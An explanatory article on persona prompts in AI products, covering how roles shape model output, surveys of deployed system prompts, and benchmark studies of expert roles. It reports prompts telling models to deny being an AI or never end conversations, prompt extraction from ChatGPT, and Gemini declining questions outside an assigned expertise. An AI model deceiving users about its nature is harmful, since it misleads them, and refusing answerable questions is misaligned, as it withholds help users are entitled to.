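# Persona Prompts in AI Products and Their Effects on Reasoning

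## What it means to give a language model a role

A persona prompt, sometimes called a role prompt, is an instruction that tells a language model to answer as a given person, profession or character, known as the assigned persona. Examples include "You are a tax adviser", "Act as a patient tutor" and "You are Sherlock Holmes". Developers of AI products use persona prompts very often, mostly to set the tone and the range of subjects. But the prompts can also change which questions the model gets right, and studies disagree about how often that happens and whether accuracy rises or falls.

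### How one sentence changes a whole answer

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to estimate what comes next. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write this task as a conditional probability, $P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \ldots w_n)$. This is the probability of each possible next token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) given all the tokens so far, which make up the context. To produce an answer, software uses these probabilities to pick one token, adds it to the context and runs the model again, repeating until the answer is complete.

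Predicting text can yield correct answers about physics and other subjects because doing it well takes a good deal of knowledge. As Marks, Lindsey and Olah point out in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), a model needs something equivalent to the multiplication algorithm to reliably continue a worked solution to 347 × 28. To continue a story about two colleagues who want the same job, it needs some representation of what each of them wants.

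Putting "You are a physics professor" before a question adds a sentence to the context that stays there for every token of the answer. In the training text, such descriptions tend to be followed by what physics professors write, or what novelists and journalists have them say, so the model becomes more likely to produce similar text. This includes equations, stated assumptions and worked examples as well as technical vocabulary. The effect compounds because each new token also joins the context. An answer that opens by listing the forces on an object will probably continue as a derivation, while one that opens with a joke probably won't. A few words at the start of the prompt can therefore affect the final numerical answer.

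### Where the sentence sits

A chatbot's context includes a system prompt as well as the messages the user types. The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions, which come before the user's first message and which the user normally doesn't see. In *prompt engineering*, its current guide for developers, OpenAI calls these instructions the "developer message", which takes priority over user messages. OpenAI compares the developer message to a function in a computer program and the user message to its arguments, because the developer sets the rules and the user supplies the input. A developer message usually begins with a section headed "Identity", which covers the assistant's purpose, communication style and goals, followed by detailed instructions.

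Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* gives a shorter example. The system prompt is one sentence, "You are a helpful coding assistant specializing in Python", and the user asks how to sort a list. Anthropic says setting a role focuses the model's behaviour and tone. This is mostly a claim about manner, and it leaves open whether the role makes the code correct more often.

Users can also assign personas, for example by opening a chat with "You are a physics professor". The sentence has less authority there than in the system prompt, and it may conflict with a persona the developer has already set. A model with a system prompt for a bank's customer service might well decline to play a pirate. Results from experiments that put the persona in the system prompt may therefore not apply to personas in user messages, and vice versa.

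### Four kinds of persona

Researchers have tried a wide range of roles. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, assigned 162 personas from 12 categories, including gender, sexual orientation and occupation. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, compiled 275 roles, including a gamer, an oracle and a hive.

Four kinds of persona recur in work on reasoning. An expert persona claims skill in a field ("You are a world-class physicist"). A social-identity persona names a race, gender, religion, disability, political leaning or similar trait. It makes no claim about skill, so it is troubling if it changes the model's accuracy. A limited-ability persona, such as a child or a layperson, implies that the speaker knows less than the model can produce. A fictional character comes with a story and often a way of talking.

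These categories of persona overlap. *From Persona to Personalization* (2024), a survey of role-playing systems, instead divides personas into demographic, character and individualized types. Its example of Socrates as a philosophy tutor fits all three: he is an ancient Greek philosopher, a particular man, and a tutor who adapts to his student. He could also count as an expert. The personas that Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026) test on competition mathematics in *PerMix-RLVR* include several maths experts, a kindergartener and a carpenter, who is also an expert, but not in mathematics.

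All of these describe the model. A prompt can also describe the user, and the two are easy to confuse, since "You are a nurse" and "The user is a nurse" differ by only a couple of words. Tseng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs*, treat them as separate lines of research, called role-playing and personalization, and *AI YOU Town* (2026), a paper on digital twins, makes the same distinction. If the user is a nurse, a good answer can skip the basics and use clinical terms, but it is still the assistant's answer. If the model is told to be the nurse, it will likely write what a nurse would write, and may refer the question to a doctor where a nurse would. Digital twins combine the two, because the model plays a profile that software has built from a user's data.

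### A chatbot as role play

Shanahan and colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2023 that an ordinary chatbot is already playing a role before a persona prompt gives it another. In the simplest design, hidden text at the start of the context describes a helpful assistant and gives some sample dialogue. The model then produces the most plausible continuation, which is whatever such an assistant would say next. Shanahan and colleagues hold that there is no authentic voice underneath and that it is "role-play all the way down". They use this framing partly so that people can apply words such as "believes" and "intends" to the character without applying them literally to the machine.

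"Role Play with Large Language Models" compares a chatbot to an actor in improvised theatre, rather than one who has studied a part in advance, and uses the game of twenty questions as an example. A person asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks it yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks for the answer. If the person regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. Until it names one, it has only a set of possible objects, which shrinks with each reply. On this account, roles work the same way. "You are a physics professor" leaves open whether the professor is careful or careless, and whether she is teaching this year or in 1950, and the rest of the conversation narrows it down.

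Shanahan and colleagues hold that the underlying system is at least as capable as all the characters it can generate combined. A model may therefore answer a question wrongly in one role and correctly in another. But a role can't supply what training left out. They imagine a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup. When it plays a knowledgeable assistant, it still names France as the champions, because a knowledgeable person would have said so in 2018. Similarly, telling a model that it is a world-class physicist can at most bring out physics it has already learned.

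An error made in character may reflect a limit of the model rather than a performance that conceals the right answer. Marks and colleagues give the example of a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The story's author may have written the mistake on purpose or may not have known better, and the line of dialogue looks the same either way. Marks and colleagues think that a well-known chatbot failure, miscounting the letter R in "strawberry", is probably a limit of the model. Their account also doesn't imply that an expert role raises accuracy, since the training text includes professors who are fluent but wrong.

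Oh and colleagues offer a simple way to picture how a role could affect correctness. They assume that a persona changes only the style in which a model works on a problem, and that each style has its own chance of success. Accuracy on problem $x$ under persona $p$ is then a weighted average:

$$\sum_s \pi(s \mid x, p)\,\mu(s, x)$$

Here $\pi(s \mid x, p)$ is the probability that the model adopts style $s$, and $\mu(s, x)$ is the probability that this style leads to the right answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that careful step-by-step working succeeds 90% of the time and a quick guess 40%. A professor persona that produces careful working in 95% of attempts is then 87.5% accurate, while a child persona that produces it in 30% of attempts is 55% accurate, even though the model's knowledge is the same in both cases. The assumption that a persona changes only the choice of style is strong,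 and Oh and colleagues themselves call their mathematical model stylized.

Shanahan and colleagues discuss role play in base models, which have only been trained to predict text, and say it is unclear how well the metaphor applies after further training. This leaves a gap in the account for commercial chatbots, which all get further training in which developers reinforce helpful and accurate replies. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, argue that the account still applies. They think further training refines one particular character, "the Assistant", and that users mostly interact with that character, though they are unsure how complete this explanation is. Lu and colleagues describe the default assistant in much the same way, with support from measurements of the models' internal activity.

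If that is right, a model has a persona even without a persona prompt, and any new role has to compete with the one it acquired in training. Lu and colleagues found that models typically took on roles such as lawyer or researcher while still identifying themselves as AI. A developer who writes "You are a lawyer" may therefore get the usual assistant writing in a lawyer's style.

### How researchers measure an effect on reasoning

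Suppose a language model is asked what a coat cost before a 20% discount if it now costs £40. The correct answer is £50. The replies below are invented to distinguish three things that a persona might change.

| Prompt | Reply | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | It cost £50, because £40 is 80% of the original price. | |
| "You are a pirate" | Fifty pound, matey! Yer forty be but four fifths o' the old price. | Voice |
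| "You are a consumer lawyer" | It cost £50, because £40 is 80% of the original price. Check that the shop really charged £50 before the sale. | Content |
| "You are a mathematics professor" | It cost £48, because 20% of £40 is £8. | Correctness |

The professor's reply is the worrying one because it is wrong but reads as smoothly as the right answer. A reader who judged the replies by their tone would have suspected the pirate's instead.

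To test whether such changes occur, researchers put the same questions to the same model with the persona and without it, using the results without it as the baseline. When questions have a definite answer, accuracy is the share the model gets right, and the persona's effect is the difference in accuracy from the baseline. Oh and colleagues also divide the lowest accuracy under any persona by the highest, so a ratio of 1 means the choice of persona made no difference. One model scored between 81.1% and 84.9% on school arithmetic problems, depending on the persona, a ratio of about 0.96. On 500 harder problems, the same model scored between 28.6% and 46.0%, a ratio of about 0.62. Some of any such gap is noise, because the ratio compares only the highest and lowest scores, but chance is very unlikely to produce a gap of seventeen points on 500 problems.

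Language models are sensitive to wording, so almost any extra sentence in a prompt will change some answers. Luz de Araujo and Roth therefore used two baselines: no persona at all, and 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant". For all seven models and all five sets of questions, the personas produced more variation than the paraphrases did. This is good evidence that the role has an effect beyond that of rewording, but it doesn't establish whether a given role helps.

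Accuracy can also stay the same when a persona changes many of a model's answers. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right at baseline. Under a persona, it gets 10 of those 80 wrong and 10 of the other 20 right. Accuracy is still 80%, but there are 20 answer flips, meaning questions the model answers correctly under one prompt and wrongly under the other. Abstentions, where the model declines to answer, make accuracy ambiguous. Suppose a model in the role of a small child gets 60 questions right and 25 wrong, and replies to the other 15 that it hasn't learned percentages yet. Its accuracy is 60% of all questions but about 71% of those it attempted. A developer would want to know which figure a study reports, because a tutor that refuses needs a different fix from one that makes mistakes.

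Researchers can also measure separately how well a model stays in character. Oh and colleagues had another model compare pairs of solutions to the same maths problems and judge which sounded more like a kindergartener, regardless of correctness.

Many models also write out intermediate steps before the final answer, a text known as the chain of thought. The model generates this text token by token, as it does the rest of its output, and the text need not show what determined the answer. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, whether 3 + 5 = 8. The written reasoning confirmed the sum, but the reply began by calling it incorrect and reversed itself a line later. They attribute this to a strong bias towards answering "No" to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic, and the written reasoning shows no sign of that bias. This is one exchange with one model, though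 they note that other researchers have documented similar contradictions in several assistants. If a chain of thought never mentions the persona, that is therefore only weak evidence that the persona had no influence. Childish talk in a chain of thought also doesn't prove that the childishness caused the mistake.

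## What deployed system prompts contain and why developers assign roles

Most AI companies keep their system prompts confidential, and some instruct their models not to reveal them. Outsiders therefore rely on the few prompts that companies publish, prompts that users have extracted from models, and code that programmers post online. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) writes that Anthropic is the only major AI lab to publish the prompts for its chat products. Estimates of the share of prompts that assign a role range from 28% to over 90%, probably because researchers counted different things.

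### A collection of 1,309 system prompts

The highest estimate comes from Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), who gathered 1,309 system prompts in July 2025 for *Who Controls the Conversation?* Only 32 came from official channels: Anthropic's release notes, a repository run by xAI, Microsoft's templates for its Azure cloud service, and two prompts from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The rest came from the most popular collections of system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site, each with at least 5,000 stars from users.

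One folder in one of those collections supplied 1,107 of the prompts. They are instructions for custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that a user sets up for a single purpose, such as teaching German to beginners or designing logos for health apps. They average about 2,800 characters, compared with nearly 12,000 for Anthropic's official prompts. The other 202 prompts are for general chatbots, coding assistants and other tools with many uses.

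Neumann and colleagues first read 41 prompts line by line, all of them either official or with text they could verify. They then ran the whole collection through LLooM, a tool that uses a language model to propose and group themes. This produced 240 concepts, which they sorted into seven topics.

| Topic | Instructions it covers |
|---|---|
| AI role and identity | Who the AI is and what part it plays, such as a writing tutor |
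| Capabilities and domain | What the AI can and can't do, and its areas of expertise |
| Communication style and structure | Tone of voice and the organisation of answers |
| Compliance, safety and security | Harmful content, the law and the user's safety |
| Deployment and operation | Available tools, the current time and other technical details |
| Values and principles | General commitments, such as objectivity and privacy |
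| Response quality | Accuracy, relevance and thoroughness |

Finally, a model scored every prompt, and 40,116 shorter segments that were mostly single sentences, against each topic. All seven topics appeared in both single-purpose and multi-purpose prompts, usually at similar rates. The two exceptions were role and identity, and instructions about deployment. Role and identity took up over 40% of the segments in single-purpose prompts, compared with over 25% in multi-purpose ones. Deployment instructions appeared in over 40% of multi-purpose prompts, compared with over 20% of single-purpose ones. This makes sense because a coding assistant needs long explanations of its tools, while a custom GPT for German lessons may need little more than a description of the teacher.

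The 40% covers more than sentences that begin "You are". The scoring question was whether a text establishes, maintains or modifies the AI's role or persona, and the concepts under this heading include "Supportive Demeanor" and "Helpfulness Priority", so an instruction to be encouraging could well count. Neumann and colleagues also warn against treating length as a measure of importance, because a directive as short as "be harmless" can matter a lot.

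Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026), in *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, cite this collection for the claim that over 90% of system prompts contain role and identity instructions. Neumann and colleagues don't give that number when they describe their topic counts, so it presumably comes from their chart of the share of prompts matching each topic. The figure is plausible for such a broad topic, but about 85% of the collection is custom GPTs, so it mostly describes what hobbyists and small developers write for single-purpose chatbots. Each prompt also counts once, so ChatGPT's has the same weight as one for a custom GPT that hardly anyone has opened. Neumann and colleagues call the sample "indicative rather than exhaustive".

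### Prompts inside ordinary software

Many prompts are sent by programs, with no user chatting with the model. A program might use the same instructions thousands of times to have a model find the dates in contracts. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2026), in *Prompts in the Wild*, collected 57,640 distinct prompts of this sort from Python code on GitHub and had a language model label their parts. Role assignment made up over 45% of the uses of prompting techniques they identified. The next most common technique, asking for machine-readable output, made up 12.9%.

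Because a single prompt can use several techniques, this figure is not the share of prompts that contain a role. Other counts in the same study allow a rough estimate of that share. The average prompt had 6.85 blocks of instructions, and 8.1% of all blocks specified a role, which works out at about 0.55 role blocks per prompt. About 55% of prompts therefore assigned a role if none had more than one such block, and the share is lower if some had two or three. The estimate also depends on the labels for block types, about 90% of which were right in a manual check.

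Mao, He and Chen (2025), in *From Prompts to Templates*, found roles in only 28.4% of 2,163 prompt templates from open-source applications as they stood in January 2024. These templates are fixed text with gaps for the user's input. When a template had a role, the role nearly always came first. The two studies used different methods to select and label prompts, so comparing them is a poor way to tell whether roles have become more popular.

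The gap between these figures and the one for custom GPTs is less puzzling. Chatbot developers have to choose an identity for their product, while a program that extracts dates doesn't need one. Perhaps more surprisingly, many such programs have one anyway. Neither study covers companies' private code, and Basmov and colleagues say prompts there may differ.

### What commercial prompts say about being an AI

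In *AISPA*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined the prompts of 88 commercial products, including 37 general chatbots and 25 coding assistants, to see whether the instructions protect users or work against them. A language model marked candidate passages under eight headings, trained annotators screened them, and three experts made the final decisions. A passage counted as problematic only if all three agreed. The results contain 2,346 protective labels and 74 problematic ones, though the abstract gives a larger total of 3,249 instructions. Of the 88 products, 34 had at least one problematic instruction.

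The audit doesn't count personas, and it excludes instructions that a product couldn't function without. Its first heading, though, is identity transparency, which covers whether the prompt has the model admit to being an AI. Products differ sharply on this. One prompt has the model explain that it isn't a person and has no body or emotions, while another includes the instruction "NEVER say you are an AI language model or an assistant."

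The experts also set aside 29 borderline passages from 15 products, several of which concern personas. One instructs the model to "GO WILD with mimicking a human being", while others give it a poetic, evasive reply for users who ask what they are talking to. One prompt casts the model as a friend and good listener, then forbids it to end the conversation or suggest doing so. Lin and colleagues worry that such roles deceive users or make them emotionally dependent. Such roles also matter for correctness in a narrow way, because some come with instructions to dodge the factual question "Are you an AI?"

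All 88 prompts came from GitHub collections of leaked or disclosed prompts, so products whose prompts are easy to extract are probably overrepresented. Some prompts may also be inauthentic, because a model asked for its instructions can make some up. For 50 of the prompts, Lin and colleagues found a version of the same product's prompt in a second collection, but only 12 of these pairs overlapped by more than 90%. Some of the differences have innocent causes, such as later versions or missing tool descriptions. For the 38 prompts without a second version, the only evidence is the collection maintainers' claim that they repeat each extraction in separate chats to check whether the text stays the same.

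### When the persona is the product

Character.AI, a platform with over 20 million active users, lets people write chatbot characters and chat with those written by others. The creator must supply a name and a greeting and can add a description and a longer definition, all of which go to a language model. For *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) collected the text behind 5.76 million of these chatbots. They analysed 2,468 English ones in detail, including 1,468 of the most popular and 1,000 chosen at random.

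| What the description sets up | Popular bots | Random bots |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate relationship with the user | 63% | 51% |
| Clearly non-intimate relationship | 5% | 6% |
| General or unspecified relationship | 32% | 43% |
| Imbalance of power | 26% | 16% |
| Obsessive or otherwise unhealthy attachment | 18% | 9% |
| Violence or abuse | 22% | 12% |

The first three rows add up to the whole sample, and the other rows overlap with them. In one popular example, a K-pop singer is a chief executive and the user is his assistant. About 8% of the popular characters belong to the mafia or another criminal gang. The typical popular bot had exchanged nearly 29 million messages with users, compared with about 800 for the typical random bot. The left-hand column is therefore a better guide to what people use, and the right-hand column to what they create.

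Besides intimacy, many users wanted a co-author for a story, often one set in an existing fictional world. Some used the characters for emotional support, and one wrote on Reddit about rehearsing situations that had triggered mental health episodes. A model's judgement could matter a great deal in a rehearsal like that, even though factual accuracy matters little in a mafia romance.

Kieserman and colleagues caution that a description records how a creator wants a bot to behave, which may not be how it behaves. Their sample is also incomplete because the site map they started from left out some popular bots, including ones that impersonate Elon Musk or are based on the Harry Potter books. Following links to creators' other work only partly made up for this.

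### What developers get from a role

Companies have more practical reasons for assigning roles. Anthropic's *keep claude in character*, a help page for developers, gives the example of AcmeBot, an assistant for an imaginary technology company. AcmeBot analyses technical documents in a professional and concise tone, refers to company standards, asks for clarification when unsure and never reveals confidential information. The name and tone give the company a consistent voice across many conversations. The other rules would work just as well without the name, but developers tend to write them as part of the character. If AcmeBot answers differently from the model without this prompt, it is hard to tell whether the identity or one of the rules caused the difference.

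A role can also help keep a product on its subject, though it usually needs support from other instructions. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (Mu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a prompt that calls the model an expert at writing cold emails, the unsolicited messages that salespeople send to prospects, and then forbids topics outside its instructions. A user who can't cancel an Apple TV subscription asks for a cold email to Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive at the time, requesting help. An expert in cold emails could write one, but the explicit limit on scope suggests the model should decline, since the user isn't selling anything.

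In teaching products, the role sets the level of instruction. Willison got ChatGPT's study mode to output its system prompt, which assigns the model the persona of "an approachable-yet-dynamic teacher" and tells it to find out the user's goals or grade level. He tried several approaches and got the same text each time, which is decent evidence that it is genuine. The word "teacher" stands in for a long list of habits, such as explaining in steps and checking that the student has followed. Not having to list such habits is a large part of the appeal of roles in general. The drawback is that the developer doesn't choose which of the model's associations with teachers the word triggers.

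Some products divide a task among several agents, copies of a model that can each take actions and pass on results. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues note that frameworks for building such systems commonly give each agent an occupation. One agent might write code as a programmer while another checks it for faults as a tester. The occupations assign each otherwise identical copy its part of the work and make the system easier for developers to follow.

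Assigning a role in a prompt also takes less work than fine-tuning, the main alternative. Fine-tuning trains the model further so that the role becomes part of its weights, the numbers that determine its output, and it requires a set of training examples for every role. A role prompt needs only a sentence, which the developer can change in seconds. According to Neumann and colleagues, xAI altered the system prompt of its "Ask Grok" feature at least three times within a week in July 2025.

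### What model providers advise and allow

Developers also assign roles because the companies that make the models have told them to. In an older page of developer advice, *system prompts*, Anthropic called role prompting the most powerful way to use a system prompt. It listed "Enhanced accuracy" as the first benefit, with legal analysis and financial modelling as examples. Anthropic's current advice on roles mentions only behaviour and tone. Anyone who learned the technique from the older page may still expect better accuracy, but experiments with expert roles give mixed support at best.

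Other prompting advice also favors assigning a role. OpenAI's guide puts identity at the start of the developer's instructions. Mao and colleagues compared four published frameworks for writing prompts, including Google Cloud's documentation, and three of them had a component for a role, profile or persona. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025) treats a missing system message as a "code smell", a programmer's term for a pattern that hints at a deeper problem. It recommends always including a system message that defines roles, goals and constraints, and its example assigns the model the role of a computer science tutor before asking it to explain recursion.

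Developers probably also assign roles out of habit. Basmov and colleagues had 85,209 prompts, and 57,640 after removing texts that appeared in more than one file, so about a third were copies. A role that one programmer added on a hunch can spread through copying without anyone testing it again. But the most copied prompt, which appeared 580 times, assigns no role. It is an instruction to answer in detail from the supplied context and to say so if the answer isn't there.

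Providers set limits on what a role can change. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rules for how its models should behave, ranks instructions in a chain of command. In the April 2025 version, which Neumann and colleagues describe, developers could override some default behaviour, but neither they nor users could override the foundational rules, such as those against generating harmful content. The creator of a custom GPT has less authority than an ordinary developer. These rules are meant to let a persona change a model's name, voice and speciality without overriding the provider's safety rules.

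A model may not behave as the rules and the prompt intend. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues point out that nobody can infer from the text of a prompt, however precise, how it will change the model's answers. The sentence "You are a senior tax adviser" might improve the tax advice in one product, worsen it in another, and have no effect on it in a third. Companies could find out by running their models with and without the sentence. According to Neumann and colleagues, model developers rarely report systematic tests of their system prompts and seem to write and revise them ad hoc.

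## Benchmark tests of expert roles

Researchers have often compared models' answers with and without a role on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. Their results look contradictory. One paper reports gains of up to 44 percentage points from expert roles, while another has "Damage Accuracy" in its title. Much of the disagreement comes from the age of the models, the choice of baseline and how software picks out the answers. In the larger tests with good controls, telling a model that it is an expert usually changes average accuracy by a percentage point or two at most.

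### Early gains from role play

Much of the early support for expert roles came from *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting* (Kong, Zhao and colleagues, 2023). They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model behind ChatGPT at the time, on twelve sets of questions. For arithmetic, the user's first message cast the model as an excellent maths teacher and the user as one of its students. The prompt then included a reply in which the model enthusiastically accepted the role, followed by the question. Kong and colleagues sampled several such replies and used the most immersive one throughout. For a task about whether a coin ends up heads or tails, they cast the model as the coin instead of a teacher.

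| Task | No role | "Let's think step by step" | Role | Model already wrote out steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 53.5% | 53.9% | 63.8% | Yes |
| SVAMP (simple word problems) | 75.3% | 76.3% | 83.8% | Yes |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 76.0% | 79.6% | 78.2% | Yes |
| Last Letter (joining the last letters of words) | 23.8% | 53.2% | 84.2% | No |
| Coin Flip | 55.2% | 98.8% | 89.4% | No |
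| Object Tracking (following swapped items) | 38.7% | 73.5% | 67.7% | No |

The role helped most on tasks where the model hadn't been showing its working. The average gain was 41 points across the three tasks of that kind and about 3 points across the other nine. When asked to join the last letters of "Williams Reza Ashton Lillian", the model without a role wrote "saznln". When given the role of a teacher, it listed the four letters one at a time and got the correct answer, "sann". Kong and colleagues concluded that role play indirectly triggers a chain of thought. If so, a developer could ask for the steps directly, and a role would help much less with a model that already writes them.

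Writing out steps doesn't explain all of the improvement, because the model was already doing this on AQuA and SVAMP and the role still added 8 to 10 points. Expertise doesn't seem to account for much of this gain either. With a farmer role, the model scored 59.8% on AQuA and 82.2% on SVAMP, which preserved most of the gain from the teacher role. Only the careless student and maths novice roles did worse than no role on both sets. Changing the wording also helped. Adding an invitation to explore the wonders of mathematics to the model's scripted reply raised the AQuA score from 61.4% to 63.8%, or six more questions out of 254.

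Kim, Yang and Jung (2024), in *Persona is a Double-edged Sword*, ran the same twelve tests on three models, and their results fit the step-by-step explanation. On Last Letter, a persona raised GPT-4's score from 19.8% to 92.8%. Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model from Meta, scored about the same without a persona (86.4%) as with one (86.1%), presumably because it had learned to spell out the letters either way.

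### Tests with many roles

Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, looked for a role that would help in general. They tested 162 roles, 112 of them occupations and the rest relationships such as "mother" or "friend", on 2,410 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used test of academic and professional knowledge. The nine models they tested came from four families and were all open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. They used a regression to estimate each role's effect while allowing for differences between models.

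No role significantly improved accuracy over asking the question alone, and some reduced it. Matching the role to the subject, such as a lawyer for a law question, raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points compared with an unrelated role, or about ten questions in 2,410. Larger models did not consistently respond better to roles. More roles lowered accuracy for Llama 3 70B than for the smaller models, while the 7B and 72B versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 showed no significant effect from any of the 162 roles.

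Zheng and colleagues also asked whether each question has its own best role. Accuracy rises a great deal if a researcher chooses the role for each question after seeing the results. They trained classifiers to predict a good role from the question, but these mostly did little better than picking at random, and did worse than random for Qwen2.5. Zheng and colleagues take the gain from hindsight as a sign that specific roles can lead to the right answer on specific questions. This is weak evidence, because with four options and 162 attempts, blind guessing would almost certainly hit the right answer at least once.

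The paper has also caused some confusion in later work. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier version, whose title asked whether "a helpful assistant" is the best role, among studies showing that a relevant persona improves performance. A citation to Zheng and colleagues may therefore support either side, depending on the version cited.

Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, found slightly better results for expert roles. They tested nine open-weight models on 27 tasks with a total of 21,575 questions, including maths problems that require a written answer. They argue that a model should do its best without being told to, so an expert role should only be expected to do no harm. Fixed roles such as "You are an expert in biology" mostly met this standard. Depending on the model, the role made no significant difference in 55% to 92% of tasks, helped in 7% to 33%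 and hurt in 11% or fewer. Expert roles tended to help or make no difference in history, and to hurt or make no difference in physics and engineering.

Models did better with narrower expert roles. Moving from a broad field to a focused one, or from a focused one to a niche, added about 0.8 points on average. However, another model wrote these roles after reading each question, so the role may have worked as a hint. For example, telling a model that it is an expert in the properties of the ceiling function reveals what the problem is about.

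The more surprising result concerns details that should make no difference. Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave the models one of twelve names ("Your name is Gustavo") or one of six favourite colours. For each task $T$ they took the worst result in the group:

$$\min_{p}\,\bigl[M(p,T) - M(\varnothing,T)\bigr]$$

Here $M(p,T)$ is accuracy with detail $p$, and $M(\varnothing,T)$ is accuracy with no persona. The worst-case difference between them was significantly below zero in 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of detail, and the largest drops were almost 30 points. Taking the worst of twelve names exaggerates the drop, since one of the twelve will often do badly by chance. But names and colours also lowered accuracy in a separate regression that didn't select the worst case. Developers often name their assistants, and few would think to test whether the name affects the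 answers.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues tried to make models less sensitive to irrelevant persona details, such as names and colours. They told the model to ignore these details, had it answer first without the persona and then revise, and combined the two methods. These measures reduced the sensitivity of the two largest models, with 70 billion parameters or more, but tended to make the problem worse in the smaller models.

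### The Wharton tests of commercial models

The two studies above left out commercial models. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Wharton School at the University of Pennsylvania, tested six: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini from OpenAI, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google. It used two hard sets of multiple-choice questions. GPQA Diamond has 198 PhD-level science questions, on which PhDs in the field score about 65% and skilled non-experts with web access about 34%. The other set was 300 engineering, law and chemistry questions from MMLU-Pro, a version of MMLU with ten options per question.

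Each model answered every question 25 times under each of twelve prompts, because answers to the same prompt can vary between runs. Eight prompts described the model as a world-class expert in a field, from physics to history, and one was a baseline with no added role. The other three assigned roles that implied limited knowledge: a layperson with no special training, a young child who sometimes mixes things up, and a four-year-old "who thinks the moon is made of cheese".

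On GPQA Diamond, no expert role reliably improved any of the six models. All three limited-knowledge roles lowered o4-mini's accuracy, and the toddler role also lowered GPT-4o's. On MMLU-Pro, five of the six models gained nothing significant from any expert role, and there were nine significant drops in accuracy. Matching the expert to the question didn't help either. On GPQA Diamond, the physics expert role did no better than the baseline on physics questions.

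Gemini 2.0 Flash was the main exception. Five expert roles raised its MMLU-Pro score, and the engineering expert added 8.9 points, with an uncertainty range of 3.3 to 14.8. With 7,500 answers per prompt, random variation between runs can't explain a gap that large, so the role probably did help this model on these questions. But Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the same family, showed no such gain. Its one significant improvement came on GPQA Diamond, where playing a young child added 9.8 points. Basil and colleagues treat both results as quirks of particular models. That seems right, because a similar gain from a child persona makes the engineering result weak evidence that expertise was what helped.

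Gemini 2.5 Flash also declined to answer in an average of 10.56 out of 25 trials when its assigned expertise didn't match the question, usually on the grounds that it lacked the relevant knowledge. It attempted the same questions when it had no assigned role. If a company prompts its assistant to act as a world-class lawyer, the assistant could therefore decline chemistry questions it would otherwise attempt.

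The Wharton design has a weakness because its baseline wasn't quite free of a role. All conditions used GPQA's usual system prompt, which calls the model "a very intelligent assistant". If that description helps at all, the baseline already had some of the benefit. This probably matters little, because Zheng and colleagues used the bare question as their baseline and also found no gain.

### Losses in small models

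Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) make the strongest claim of harm in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*. They wrote each persona at three lengths, from a label of about five tokens, such as "You are a mathematician", to a paragraph of about 150 tokens on the expert's skills and habits. On the full MMLU test of 14,042 questions, accuracy fell from 71.6% with no persona to 68.0% with the shortest and 66.3% with the longest. These figures appear to be for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model whose baseline is 71.7% in the paper's detailed results.

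To score the model, software showed it five solved examples and a new question, then took the letter from A to D to which the model assigned the highest probability. Because the model didn't write an answer, tone and layout can't affect the score. But a persona also can't help by drawing out written steps, and few products use a model this way.

The detailed results compare each model's baseline with a persona meant to match the subject.

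| MMLU subjects | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 68.3% → 68.3% | 58.9% → 45.1% | 50.9% → 48.4% |
| Humanities | 63.6% → 63.6% | 65.1% → 50.6% | 54.6% → 54.4% |
| Social sciences | 82.7% → 78.1% | 77.3% → 21.8% | 69.5% → 66.3% |
| Other | 76.4% → 70.7% | 74.2% → 68.0% | 67.1% → 66.4% |
| Overall | 71.7% → 69.0% | 68.4% → 46.3% | 59.8% → 58.4% |

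In these results, Qwen2.5-7B lost accuracy only in the social sciences and "other" subjects. Hu and colleagues had no expert persona for those two groups, so they used a description of a "highly capable and genuinely helpful assistant" instead. The science and humanities experts left Qwen's scores unchanged. This doesn't fit the paper's statement that expert personas lowered accuracy in all four groups, and it weakens the case that claims of expertise caused the loss.

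Llama's 21.8% in the social sciences is also strange, because random guessing would give about 25%. Loss of access to knowledge can't fully explain a score below chance. The model may have begun to favour one answer letter, or the scoring may have been faulty. The results are still a reason to leave unnecessary persona text out of prompts for small models that sort or label things, but they don't establish that expert personas make a model less able to recall facts.

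Results for written answers are more mixed. Hu and colleagues used MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part tasks for which a larger model marks the replies out of 10. With long personas, scores rose in writing, role play, reasoning, science and extraction (pulling specified information out of a text), and fell in maths, humanities and coding. Extraction gained the most, at 0.65 points, and coding fell by the same amount. Each category has only ten tasks, so changes of this size could easily be noise. Qwen's average over all eight categories barely changed, from 7.56 to 7.53, while Mistral's fell from 8.74 to 7.16.

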